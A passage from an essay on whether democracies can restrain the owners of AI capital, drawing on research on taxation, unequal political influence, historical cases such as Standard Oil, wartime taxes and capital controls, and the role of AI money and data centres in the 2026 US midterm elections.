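Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, looked for those limits with a formal model. In the model, wage earners live on their pay and government transfers, while owners receive the profits and decide how much to consume and how much to invest. Investment determines future output, so wage earners depend on the owners' decision. The government wants to give wage earners more without reducing investment.

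Suppose an economy produces 100. Wage earners receive 60 and owners receive 40, of which they invest 20 and consume 20. A tax on all the owners' profits would cut the return on new investment, so they might invest less.

If the government taxes only the profits that owners take out to consume, at 50%, and gives the revenue to wage earners, then wage earners consume 70, owners consume 10, and investment stays at 20. Like the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend, this tax leaves the return on investment unchanged. An owner who can earn 10% a year keeps $50 if she takes out $100 today, or $55 if she invests it for a year first. Even at a rate of 90%, owners could go on investing 20 while consuming only 2. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that almost any division of consumption between the two groups is compatible with continued private investment, if the government chooses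 the right taxes and transfers.

A tax can reduce investment before it takes effect. If our owner expects the 50% tax to begin next year, she can take out $100 now and keep all of it, or invest it and keep $55 a year later. If she cares only about the average outcome, a chance of about 18% that the tax will begin is enough to make taking the money out now the better choice. Some owners might instead save more to cushion themselves against the tax, but in the model, investment falls while owners expect the policy and the government has not yet introduced it.

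This is a particular problem for democracies. A dictator can announce a tax overnight, while a party in a democracy usually campaigns on it for months and then debates it in parliament. Investment and jobs may suffer before the government has collected anything, and voters may then turn against a tax that would have done no harm once in force. A government can shorten this period by backdating the tax to the day it was announced, but it cannot easily backdate it to the start of an election campaign.

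The model has two gaps that matter for AI. Its result depends on owners paying the tax wherever they spend their money, and some could avoid it by moving abroad. The model also deals with who consumes what and leaves owners in charge of investment, so a founder who reinvests her profits would keep her power over the company, as she would under other consumption taxes.

### Do the rich get the policies they want?

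*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure unequal influence. They used 1,779 questions from national surveys from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed change in policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine tenths of the population. They also recorded which side the major interest groups took and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

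When Gilens and Page tested them separately, the preferences of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted what the government did. The coefficients, which measure how strongly adoption rose with support, were 0.64 for the middle, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When all three were in one model, the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for the middle. Once Gilens and Page knew what the affluent and interest groups wanted, knowing what the middle wanted barely improved their predictions. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their result.

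Middle earners and the affluent mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group a government is following. The correlation between the two groups' answers was 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it was still 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error.

Bashir (2015) tested Gilens and Page's method on artificial data in which he had set the true influence of middle-income people. When he set it at about half that of the affluent, the method's estimate of it was practically zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens and Page rejected this test, saying that his artificial data did not match their real data. They have a point, because correlation between two groups' preferences normally makes estimates less precise without pushing one of them towards zero. Bashir's simpler check is harder to dismiss. On the 185 questions where a majority of middle-income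 people disagreed with a majority of the affluent, the middle-income majority got its way 47% of the time.

*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, examines the same 185 cases more closely. The rich and the middle had agreed on the other 1,594 questions, or 89.6%. Where they disagreed, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference small enough to be chance. But 67 of the middle's 87 wins were cases where a proposal the rich favoured failed. Most proposals in American politics fail, which gives an advantage to a group that wants things to stay as they are. When the rich wanted a change and the middle did not, the government adopted it 37% of the time, compared with 26% in the reverse case.

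Adding people at the 10th percentile gives a fuller picture:

| Groups in which a majority favoured the change | Questions | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 24% |
| Poor only | 70 | 19% |
| Middle only | 24 | 38% |
| Rich only | 91 | 38% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20% |
| Poor and rich | 16 | 31% |
| Middle and rich | 97 | 34% |
| All three | 881 | 40% |

Some of these sets of proposals are small, and the figure for those that only the middle supported rests on nine adopted policies. Still, proposals that the poor and the middle supported but the rich opposed were adopted no more often than proposals that no income group supported. The table also suggests that public opinion of any kind matters little, since proposals with majority support in all three income groups failed 60% of the time.

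The rich won liberal policies as well as conservative ones. Branham and colleagues count 15 conservative and 8 liberal changes that passed with the support of the rich against the wishes of the middle, and one of the liberal changes widened access to the abortion pill RU-486. In 22 years, no conservative change passed that the middle supported and the rich opposed.

Majorities are a crude measure of support because 51% and 90% count the same. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, instead compares how groups rank proposals. In one example, 72% of middle earners want more money for schools and 52% want a higher minimum wage, while among the affluent the figures are 60% and 40%. The groups differ by 12 points on both questions, yet a politician who listened to either would fund schools first. Enns finds that such agreement on priorities is common. Even on the questions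 where the two groups differed by more than 10 points, their answers had a correlation of 0.68. If politicians had followed the middle as closely as they seemed to follow the affluent, policy would have been much the same.

From 1999 to 2004, the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats mattered far more than the gap between middle-income and affluent people. Strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed by more than 10 points on 72% of questions, while middle-income and affluent people differed that much on 18%. Policy followed the Republicans, whose party controlled most of the government at the time.

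Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that getting the policy you want is different from having influence over it. A tenant whose landlord happens to like the same colour gets the wall she wants, but she has no say in it and won't get her choice when their tastes differ. This seems to me the part of the dispute that bears most directly on AI.

Middle earners live mainly on wages, and the affluent own most of the shares. If AI cut wages and raised the value of those shares, the two groups could start to disagree about taxes far more often. Middle earners could then no longer count on getting the policies they want because the affluent want them too.

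The argument continued in 2026. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much of the original finding his criticism removes. Enns's newer work also finds that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent favour them more than other groups do, and Gelman thought this sounded close to what Gilens had said all along. Enns replied that if this is an advantage, it works through a completely different mechanism. Branham and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. Among proposals that majorities of both the rich and the middle class supported, the government adopted 44% of those the rich liked more and 35% of those the middle class liked more.

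Research beyond this dataset mostly points the same way. Elkjær and Klitgaard's *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that political outcomes generally reflect the preferences of the rich better than those of poorer citizens, though results varied widely between studies and statistical models. WealthPol's summary of the review, *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, reports that European studies find, on average, as much inequality in responsiveness as American ones. Most European countries limit campaign money more strictly than the United States does, so donations are unlikely to explain all of this inequality.

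Research supports the claim that affluent Americans have a modest advantage in influencing policy, mostly in getting changes adopted, and that the poor do worst. The stronger claim that ordinary Americans have no influence has not held up well. But "affluent" in these studies means roughly the top fifth of earners, as Enns told Gelman. That group includes dentists and senior engineers, and surveys reach too few billionaires to support conclusions about them. The studies also cover only proposals that pollsters chose to ask about, so they miss most technical rules and any idea that a minister gave up before it became public.

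### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied some of those technical rules in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. Few voters follow this subject. He found that organised managers mostly got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power.

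Managers have advantages in such disputes that have little to do with donations. They know the subject better than most members of parliament, they sit on the working groups that draft the rules, and journalists call them for explanations. A politician who opposes them takes on a lot of work that voters won't notice. Expertise matters less relative to votes once a subject reaches the front pages. Culpepper's contrasting case was executive pay, where public anger drew in politicians who would otherwise have left the matter to company boards.

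His theory helps explain how business can be powerful even if surveys show only a modest advantage for the affluent. Pollsters ask about subjects people have heard of, which are the ones where business should have the least influence.

### Growth, jobs and attention in the age of AI

Lindblom's argument implies that AI companies gain power when the economy depends on their investment. There is some evidence that the American economy does. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it was about 4% of output. He cautioned that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have helped other industries to grow. Chips also have short lives and need frequent replacement, which should add to the companies' power.

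There is much less evidence that politicians hold back for this reason. Presidents and governors who oppose strict AI rules talk about growth, but also about China, and some may just dislike regulation. The Texas pause on data centres is weak evidence against the theory. A governor who wanted investment still stopped projects worth many billions of dollars, but the environmental permits soon resumed.

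In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, describes an extreme form of this power, which he considers unlikely and does not test. In his scenario, governments that badly need growth and fear foreign competitors give AI companies their own, looser set of laws. The companies use this advantage to buy firms in energy, logistics and other industries. Eventually they can cause the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to their systems. Carvalho adds that this depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. If hospitals and offices could switch to another model within a week, the companies would have little leverage.

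Low employment, however, could weaken AI companies' influence. General Motors had more than 600,000 American employees in 1979, and a threat to close its plants frightened politicians in many states. OpenAI had a few thousand employees in 2025. A data centre needs many builders but few permanent staff. If AI replaces workers, voters might welcome a fall in AI investment, and Lindblom's punishment would lose much of its force. But these staff numbers don't show that politicians treat companies with few employees more harshly. Amazon, a large AI investor that employs about 1.5 million people, can still threaten to cut jobs. Other companies could use Carvalho's threat instead. Carrying it out would be a deliberate act by an identifiable company, so a government could at least forbid it or prepare for it, which it cannot do when thousands of investors each decide to wait.

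Culpepper's theory predicts that AI companies will lose more often as the public pays more attention. Several of the American disputes fit. The Senate rejected the widely reported moratorium on state AI laws, and Minnesota banned software that makes fake nudes, a harm that anyone can understand. Utah's safety bill drew much less attention outside the state, and it failed after the White House objected. But these are only a handful of cases, and examples that fit are easy to find once the results are known. A proper test would measure news coverage of many AI bills before the votes and compare the outcomes.

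It is also uncertain how angry the public will be about lost work. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own jobs. People who think the damage will happen to someone else may not follow the issue for long. Even when people do follow it, their attention tends to fade once a law passes, and few voters know about the committees that then write the technical standards.

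## When have democratic states restrained capital before?

Public attention has sometimes lasted long enough to defeat a very powerful company. In November 1902, the journalist Ida Tarbell began publishing her history of Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining. The US government sued the company in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 parts. The ruling came more than eight years after Tarbell's first article and twenty-one years after Congress passed the Sherman Act.

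### The trusts and the New Deal

The Sherman Act achieved little at first. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that refined almost all American sugar, because the judges did not count manufacturing as interstate commerce. Enforcement increased under President Theodore Roosevelt. In 1903 Congress created a Bureau of Corporations that could demand companies' records, and its investigators documented the secret discounts that railways gave Standard Oil. The company could not escape enforcement by moving abroad, because its refineries, pipelines and most of its customers were in the United States.

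John D. Rockefeller, the main owner of Standard Oil, grew richer after the company was broken up, because he received shares in all the new companies and their prices rose. Breaking up an AI monopoly could likewise leave its owners as rich as before.

The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, went further and much faster. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed when he took office in March 1933. Senate hearings had discredited the bankers, and that spring the public learned that J. P. Morgan Jr. had paid no US income tax for 1931 and 1932. Within two and a half years, Roosevelt signed laws that separated ordinary banking from investment banking, insured deposits, created a stock market regulator and gave workers the right to bargain collectively. This fits Block's argument that governments have more freedom in a depression.

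The Supreme Court struck down several early New Deal laws. It upheld the National Labor Relations Act by five votes to four in 1937, after Roosevelt had won 46 of 48 states and threatened to add judges to the court. Union membership roughly tripled between 1933 and the end of the decade. Congress began to restrict unions again in 1947, and in 1999 it repealed what remained of the separation between commercial and investment banks. The New Deal's deposit insurance and stock market regulator still exist.

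### Who pays for a war

The steepest taxes on the rich came with the world wars. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the first chapter of their 2016 book *Taxing the Rich*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage use tax laws from 20 countries, mostly in North America and Western Europe, to explain when governments taxed the rich most heavily. Their data cover 1800 to 2013 and record the top rates of income and inheritance tax, which apply to the last dollar of the largest incomes and fortunes. A high top rate can be misleading if hardly anyone pays it, so they also collected the full schedule of rates for half of the countries and calculated what the rich actually paid in income tax for six. The top rates were mostly a good guide to how heavily the rich were taxed.

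All 20 countries eventually gave every man the vote, but those that did so early did not raise taxes on the rich early, which suggests that the vote did not lead to heavy taxes on them. Scheve and Stasavage find that democracies were also slow to raise inheritance taxes, which need far less administration than income taxes, so a lack of officials to assess high incomes does not seem to explain the delay. Secret ballots and direct elections made surprisingly little difference. Governments rarely responded to high inequality by introducing high taxes on the rich, although such taxes tended to reduce later inequality.

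Before 1914, top income tax rates had never exceeded 10% and inheritance tax rates had never exceeded 15%, Scheve said in Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. During the First World War and its aftermath, the top income tax rate rose from 7% to 77% in the United States, from 2% to 50% in France and from 21.9% to 72.5% in Canada, according to the two researchers' figures, quoted by Michigan Radio. *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, their earlier article, also finds strong evidence that mass mobilisation affected inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000, and little evidence that the vote did. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez tested the idea separately, counting wars in which more than 2% of a country's population served. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) reports that she too concluded that progressive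 income taxes came from war and not from democracy.

*Taxation as Compensation*, The New Rambler's review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, reports their argument that the cost of war explains why governments raised taxes in general, but not why they raised them so much more on the rich.

Their own explanation is about fairness. Some people think everyone should pay the same tax rate, while others think the rich should pay a higher one because a dollar means less to a millionaire than to a clerk. Neither side usually persuades the other. War gave supporters of high taxes a new argument, that the state was already treating people unequally and the rich owed something in return. Governments drafted young men but not capital, and orders for weapons and uniforms made many owners richer. Wealthy men were also more likely to avoid service, if only because they were older. Britain's Labour Party demanded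 a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Even people who preferred a single rate could accept this argument, since they too wanted equal treatment from the state.

Over the following decades the argument became less persuasive. The average top income tax rate in the OECD countries fell from 70% in 1975 to 50% in 2005. Governments still needed money, since average revenue in the countries Scheve and Stasavage studied grew from 20% of national output in 1950 to 43% by the end of the century. The two scholars doubt that campaign donations explain the fall, because Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden did so in 2004, even though private money played a much smaller part in politics there than in the United States.

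The study covers twenty countries over two centuries, but most of its evidence comes from two wars that hit many of them at the same time. The wars also brought inflation, fear of revolution and stronger labour parties, whose effects are hard to separate from those of conscription. And the United States raised its top rate from 25% to 63% in 1932, during a depression in peacetime. The study makes a good case that the vote was not enough, but it does not show that the vote was unnecessary, since Scheve and Stasavage expect arguments about compensation to arise mostly in democracies, where people think they have a right to equal treatment.

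War raised taxes on the rich more in some countries than in others. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, finds that among the countries that fought, those that lost much of their capital raised these taxes much less, because their governments wanted owners to rebuild. He also finds this reasoning in West German tax debates after 1945. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, use data from up to 18 countries and find that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the money to prevent the increase.

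The two findings have opposite implications for a country in ruins, where owners are weak and so easier to restrain, but the government badly needs them to invest. For AI, both findings suggest that restraint will be hard, because the owners have plenty of money and many governments are anxious for them to build more data centres.

### Does only catastrophe level wealth?

The historian Walter Scheidel is much more pessimistic. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), an extract from his book *The Great Leveler*, he argues that only mass warfare, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly plagues have done this. He thinks modest reforms to help the middle class are possible, but he sees "no plausible way to vote, regulate, or teach society back" to the equality of the post-war decades (quoted in Boing Boing's *Catastrophes are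 reliable levelers of inequality; inequality creates catastrophes*, 2017).

The four forces work in different ways. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the surviving labourers could demand higher wages because labour was scarce. AI that replaced workers would weaken their bargaining position by giving employers more substitutes. The world wars destroyed factories and fortunes, and they also led to the taxes that Scheve and Stasavage describe. Such taxes do not obviously depend on mass death, if citizens can find another reason to think that the rich owe them compensation.

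Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, accepts that violence and levelling often went together but criticises Scheidel for collecting cases that fit his argument. A proper test would also look for catastrophes that left inequality unchanged and for falls in inequality that happened without one. Inequality fell without catastrophe in several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s, though only briefly, and it fell sharply in neutral Portugal during the Second World War. Hoyer also suspects that reforms that do little individually could achieve more together over several decades. In Oxfam's *The Great Leveller*, Duncan Green adds that many developing countries, in Latin America and elsewhere, have reduced inequality in recent decades.

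The economist Daniel Waldenström disputes the history of how wealth became more equal in rich countries. *Wealth and History* (Waldenström 2021) attributes much of the change to ordinary people acquiring homes and pensions. Homes and pensions rose from about 25% of all wealth in 1890 to almost three quarters by 2010, according to the Independent Institute's review of his later book. On this account, Western countries became more equal mainly because people at the bottom became wealthier.

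This is a strong objection to Scheidel, but it is less reassuring about AI. Most families paid for their homes and pensions out of wages. If wages shrank, the next generation could not easily do the same, unless governments gave people assets in some other way.

### Keeping money at home

For about thirty years after the Second World War, rich people in many democracies could not freely move their money abroad. The 1944 Bretton Woods agreement among 44 countries let governments control capital movements. Its negotiators remembered how investors had fled from one currency to another between the wars. They also wanted governments to be able to set interest rates to suit their own economies, which is hard to do alongside fixed exchange rates if money can leave whenever it can earn more elsewhere.

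Britain had some of the strictest capital controls. Residents who wanted to buy American shares usually had to pay a premium for currency from a limited pool. In the late 1960s even holidaymakers could take only £50 in foreign currency out of the sterling area. In the 1970s Britain taxed the highest investment incomes at 98%, which it could hardly have attempted if investors had been free to send their savings to Switzerland.

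Companies could evade the controls and shift money abroad by misstating the prices of imports and exports, and from the late 1950s Britain itself let banks in London trade dollars beyond the reach of American rules. Governments also had less need of the controls after they gave up fixed exchange rates in 1973. The United States ended its restrictions in 1974, and Britain did so in 1979. In 1983 the Socialist president François Mitterrand tightened France's controls during a run on the franc, but he abandoned much of his economic programme anyway. The European Community required most of its members to let capital move freely from July 1990.

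Capital controls, as well as war, may help explain high taxes. Genschel and colleagues (2023), who study inheritance taxes in 87 countries, doubt that capital flight alone explains the decline of these taxes, because capital could also cross borders easily in the nineteenth century, when many countries were introducing them. But those early taxes were low, and very high rates lasted longest in the decades when many owners could not move their capital abroad. Capital controls may therefore have helped states collect the high taxes that conscription had made popular.

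A democracy can still bring back capital controls in an emergency. Iceland did so in November 2008, after its banks collapsed, and kept most of them until 2017.

### After the 2008 crisis

Elsewhere, governments rescued their banks with public money and then regulated them more strictly. International rules agreed in 2010 raised the core capital that banks should hold from 2% to 7% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $100 billion in such assets now needs $7 billion of its shareholders' money to absorb losses.

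In the United States, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 and left regulators to write hundreds of detailed rules. Regulators did not finish the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from speculating with their own money, until December 2013, when few voters were still paying attention. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had lobbied for a higher threshold, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. Economists disagree about whether the old rules would have saved it, since its managers had made an ordinary mistake about interest rates that supervisors noticed but did not stop.

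The crisis also affected taxes on the rich. Limberg (2019), in *‘Tax the rich’?*, compares changes in top income tax rates across 122 countries between 2006 and 2014, matching countries that had a financial crisis with similar ones that did not. He estimates that a crisis raised the top rate by about four percentage points relative to the change in countries without one. Ireland raised its top rate from 41% to 48% under a conservative government.

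Limberg argues that bank rescues, like conscription, made people feel that the state had favoured the rich. He tests this against the simpler explanation that governments needed money. Crisis countries did not raise consumption taxes more than others did, although these taxes usually bring in more revenue. Rising public debt led to higher top rates only in countries that had been through the crisis. *What's fair?* (Limberg 2020), a survey study, finds that people in those countries also wanted more progressive taxes. The effect on top rates is small next to the 70 points that the First World War added in the United States, but it shows that war is not the only possible trigger.

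### China without voters

China's campaign against its technology companies, which began with the Ant Group listing in November 2020, was harsher than anything a democracy did in these years. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, regulators removed it from app stores. A year later they fined it 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. They also banned companies that taught school subjects from making a profit, and limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week. Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for social programmes.

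The Chinese leadership did not need an election or an independent court to do this. The companies depended on Chinese users and Chinese licences, so they could not move their business abroad. Parents may well have welcomed the limits on tutoring fees and games, but had no say in them.

The campaign cost Chinese technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, and New Oriental, a tutoring company, dismissed 60,000 people. Youth unemployment passed 20% in 2023, though pandemic lockdowns and a property slump make it impossible to say how much of this came from the crackdown. Surprise is an advantage for dictators in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, but in China it created a new problem because investors could not tell which industry the government would target next.

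Officials began to retreat in April 2022, when the party's leadership promised to support internet companies. The campaign largely ended in July 2023 with a fine of about 7 billion yuan for Ant. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma to a meeting of business leaders and urged them to be confident. But Ma had already given up control of Ant, and tutoring companies did not get their old business back. A fall in investment, the punishment Lindblom described, can evidently change the behaviour of a government that never faces voters.

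### Attempts that failed

Apart from the first years of the Sherman Act, these are mostly cases in which a government achieved some restraint. Looking only at such cases makes restraint seem more common than it is. Congress introduced an income tax in 1894, for instance, but the Supreme Court struck it down a year later. Supporters had to amend the Constitution, which took until 1913.

Sweden's wage-earner funds are closer to what Bernie Sanders now proposes. In 1976 the main trade union federation adopted a plan by its economist Rudolf Meidner. Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to funds run by the unions. A company that earned 10% of its value every year would issue shares worth 2% of its value, so the funds would own half the company after about 35 years.

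The plan failed even though around four fifths of Swedish workers belonged to a union and the Social Democrats had governed for 44 years. Business owners campaigned hard against it, many voters disliked the idea of unions owning companies, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that year, and a centre-right government dissolved the funds in 1992.

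Even a list of failures leaves out plans that politicians dropped before making them public. Scheve and Stasavage partly avoid this problem by recording tax rates in every country and period, whether or not anyone tried to raise them.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

| Case | War or crisis | Organised labour | Public attention | Owners tied to the country | Capable agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
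| Standard Oil | No | Weak | High | Yes | Yes |
| New Deal | Depression | Weak at first, then strong | High | Mostly | Partly new |
| Wartime taxes | War | Growing | High | Mostly | Yes |
| Capital controls | After depression and war | Strong | Low | Yes, by law | Yes |
| Bank rules after 2008 | Financial crisis | Weak | High for about two years | Partly | Partly |
| China, 2020–2022 | No | No independent unions | Managed by the state | Mostly | Yes |
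| Swedish funds (failed) | No | Very strong | High, often hostile | Mostly | Yes |

No condition in the table guarantees success, as Sweden shows. The successful cases are most alike in the last two columns. Governments usually had officials who could enforce the rules, and owners usually could not easily take their business elsewhere.

A slow loss of jobs to AI might never feel like a crisis, because it would reach call centres one year and accounting firms another. A crash in AI shares is a more likely trigger, especially if governments rescued the companies, since voters could then demand compensation as they did after 2008. Supporters of higher taxes could also point to favours the state already grants, such as tax deductions that may subsidise data centres. Sanders's main argument is about what AI companies took from human culture. On Scheve and Stasavage's theory, an argument about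 what the government gave them might persuade more people. The two scholars expect only moderate tax increases in peacetime. They note that precision weapons and drones have made mass armies unnecessary, and military AI would probably continue that trend.

Of the conditions for restraining capital, AI most directly threatens organised labour. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Some unions have still won limits on automation, including those of Hollywood writers in 2023 and East Coast dockworkers in their latest contract. Both groups could stop work that their employers needed. A strike by workers whom software can replace costs the employer much less, and may even speed up their replacement.

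AI has the public's attention in 2026, but that attention would have to last. Standard Oil sold much the same product in 1911 as in 1902, when Ida Tarbell began writing about it. An AI developer would go through five or six generations of models in that time, and the public might have become angry about a different issue.

Owners would find it hardest to leave the United States, where most of the leading developers outside China have their headquarters, staff and largest data centres. A country that only buys AI could tax the fees sent abroad, which would be a modern and much narrower form of capital control. But it might face American retaliation, as Canada did.

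Agencies may be the easiest of the conditions to create. In 1934 Roosevelt chose Joseph Kennedy, who had made a fortune in the stock market, to run its new regulator because he knew the tricks traders used. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 and soon recruited researchers from leading AI companies. Some of these companies let the institute test their models before release, but they cooperate voluntarily, and it cannot order them to change or withdraw a model.

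## What happens when AI and large fortunes are put to a vote?

Only legislators could give such an institute the power to withdraw a model, and they are more likely to do so if they think voters want it. The American elections of 3 November 2026 offer some evidence of what voters want. Democrats won both chambers of Congress after a campaign in which people argued about AI almost everywhere and technology investors spent hundreds of millions of dollars. On the same day, voters in several states decided ballot measures on data centres and taxes on the rich, including a California tax on billionaires' fortunes.

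### Two networks, both with AI money

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It can, for example, buy television advertisements that praise or attack a candidate. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026, and each had one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stricter rules. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the group $1 million, and the company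 gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies, and neither side's victory would have been a clear defeat for the industry.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, according to a Bloomberg count that NDTV Profit carried about two days after the vote, when two races were still undecided. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. A tracker that Stan cites found only $79 million of AI super PAC money in House and Senate races, so the two groups' totals probably include other kinds of spending.

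A success rate of 85% against 59% is weak evidence of influence. Suppose a group backs 40 members of Congress who each have a 95% chance of re-election. It can expect 38 wins even if its advertisements persuade nobody. A second group backs ten candidates and raises each one's chance of winning from 30% to 50%. It can expect only five wins, but that is two more than it could expect without its spending.

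Leading the Future mostly resembled the first group. It spent about $10 million in the general election, largely on safe seats, where one party nearly always wins. Sledge calculated that by late October, the AI super PACs had put 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

Donors who back a candidate who is almost certain to win can still get a meeting with her later. A large fund can also work as a threat. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, became known in 2024 for attacking candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and rewarding those who might help. Legislators who fear similar attacks may quietly drop an AI bill.

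But winners do not always do what their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

### A primary in New York and an upset in South Carolina

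The two networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The district was going to nominate a supporter of AI regulation whoever won, which weakens the result as a warning to other politicians. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes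 of a seat. Calvin was not a neutral observer, and Public First's $15 million may explain as much of Bores's rise as the backlash does.

The attack also cost Leading the Future money. Brockman, who had already given it $25 million in 2026, dropped a plan to give the same amount again after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October he would not donate again. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

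Groups linked to Leading the Future spent heavily on one close race in the autumn. They put $4.8 million, or $4.1 million by Bloomberg's count, into helping Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, keep her seat. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

AI money did not necessarily drive voters away. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the money arrived in the final weeks, when Graham was already in trouble. Donors who mainly try to rescue struggling candidates will often lose, even if their advertisements help. Republicans also lost in places where AI super PACs were not the main spenders. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and Democrats won nearly every statewide race there.

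Both AI networks were small compared with donors like Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections as a whole. A politician who wants to please the technology industry may care more about a few very rich people than about any organised AI lobby.

### Did AI decide the election?

In the NBC News exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. About three quarters would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed one too, but still voted Republican.

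In total, 56% of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor, but they could give the same answer about as many subjects as they liked. In CBS News (2026), the network's overview of its exit poll, about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

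Voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party. Trump's approval stood at 38%. Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and attacking Iran had been the wrong decision, according to CBS News (2026). Around four in ten told the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 people, that they had voted "to express opposition" to him (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes Democratic voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues matter most.

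The agreement between NBC and CBS is also weaker confirmation than it looks. In 2025 the big television networks and the Associated Press shared a single survey by the research company SSRS, according to CBS News. If they shared one again, NBC and CBS were reporting many of the same interviews.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) is the best attempt to isolate the effect of AI. It uses an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which people who opposed data centres in their community were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But causation could run the other way, because people who had already chosen the Democrats may have adopted the party's view of data centres. Voters also did not favour the Democrats on AI in the months before the election. In July, 51% of adults told Pew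 Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Republicans had a small lead on the subject in a September New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.

### Data centres and the income from AI

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres. However, 21 of these were in Ohio, and the measures ranged from bans to rules about permits and zoning, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). People in places that hold such votes are also likely to have been angry already.

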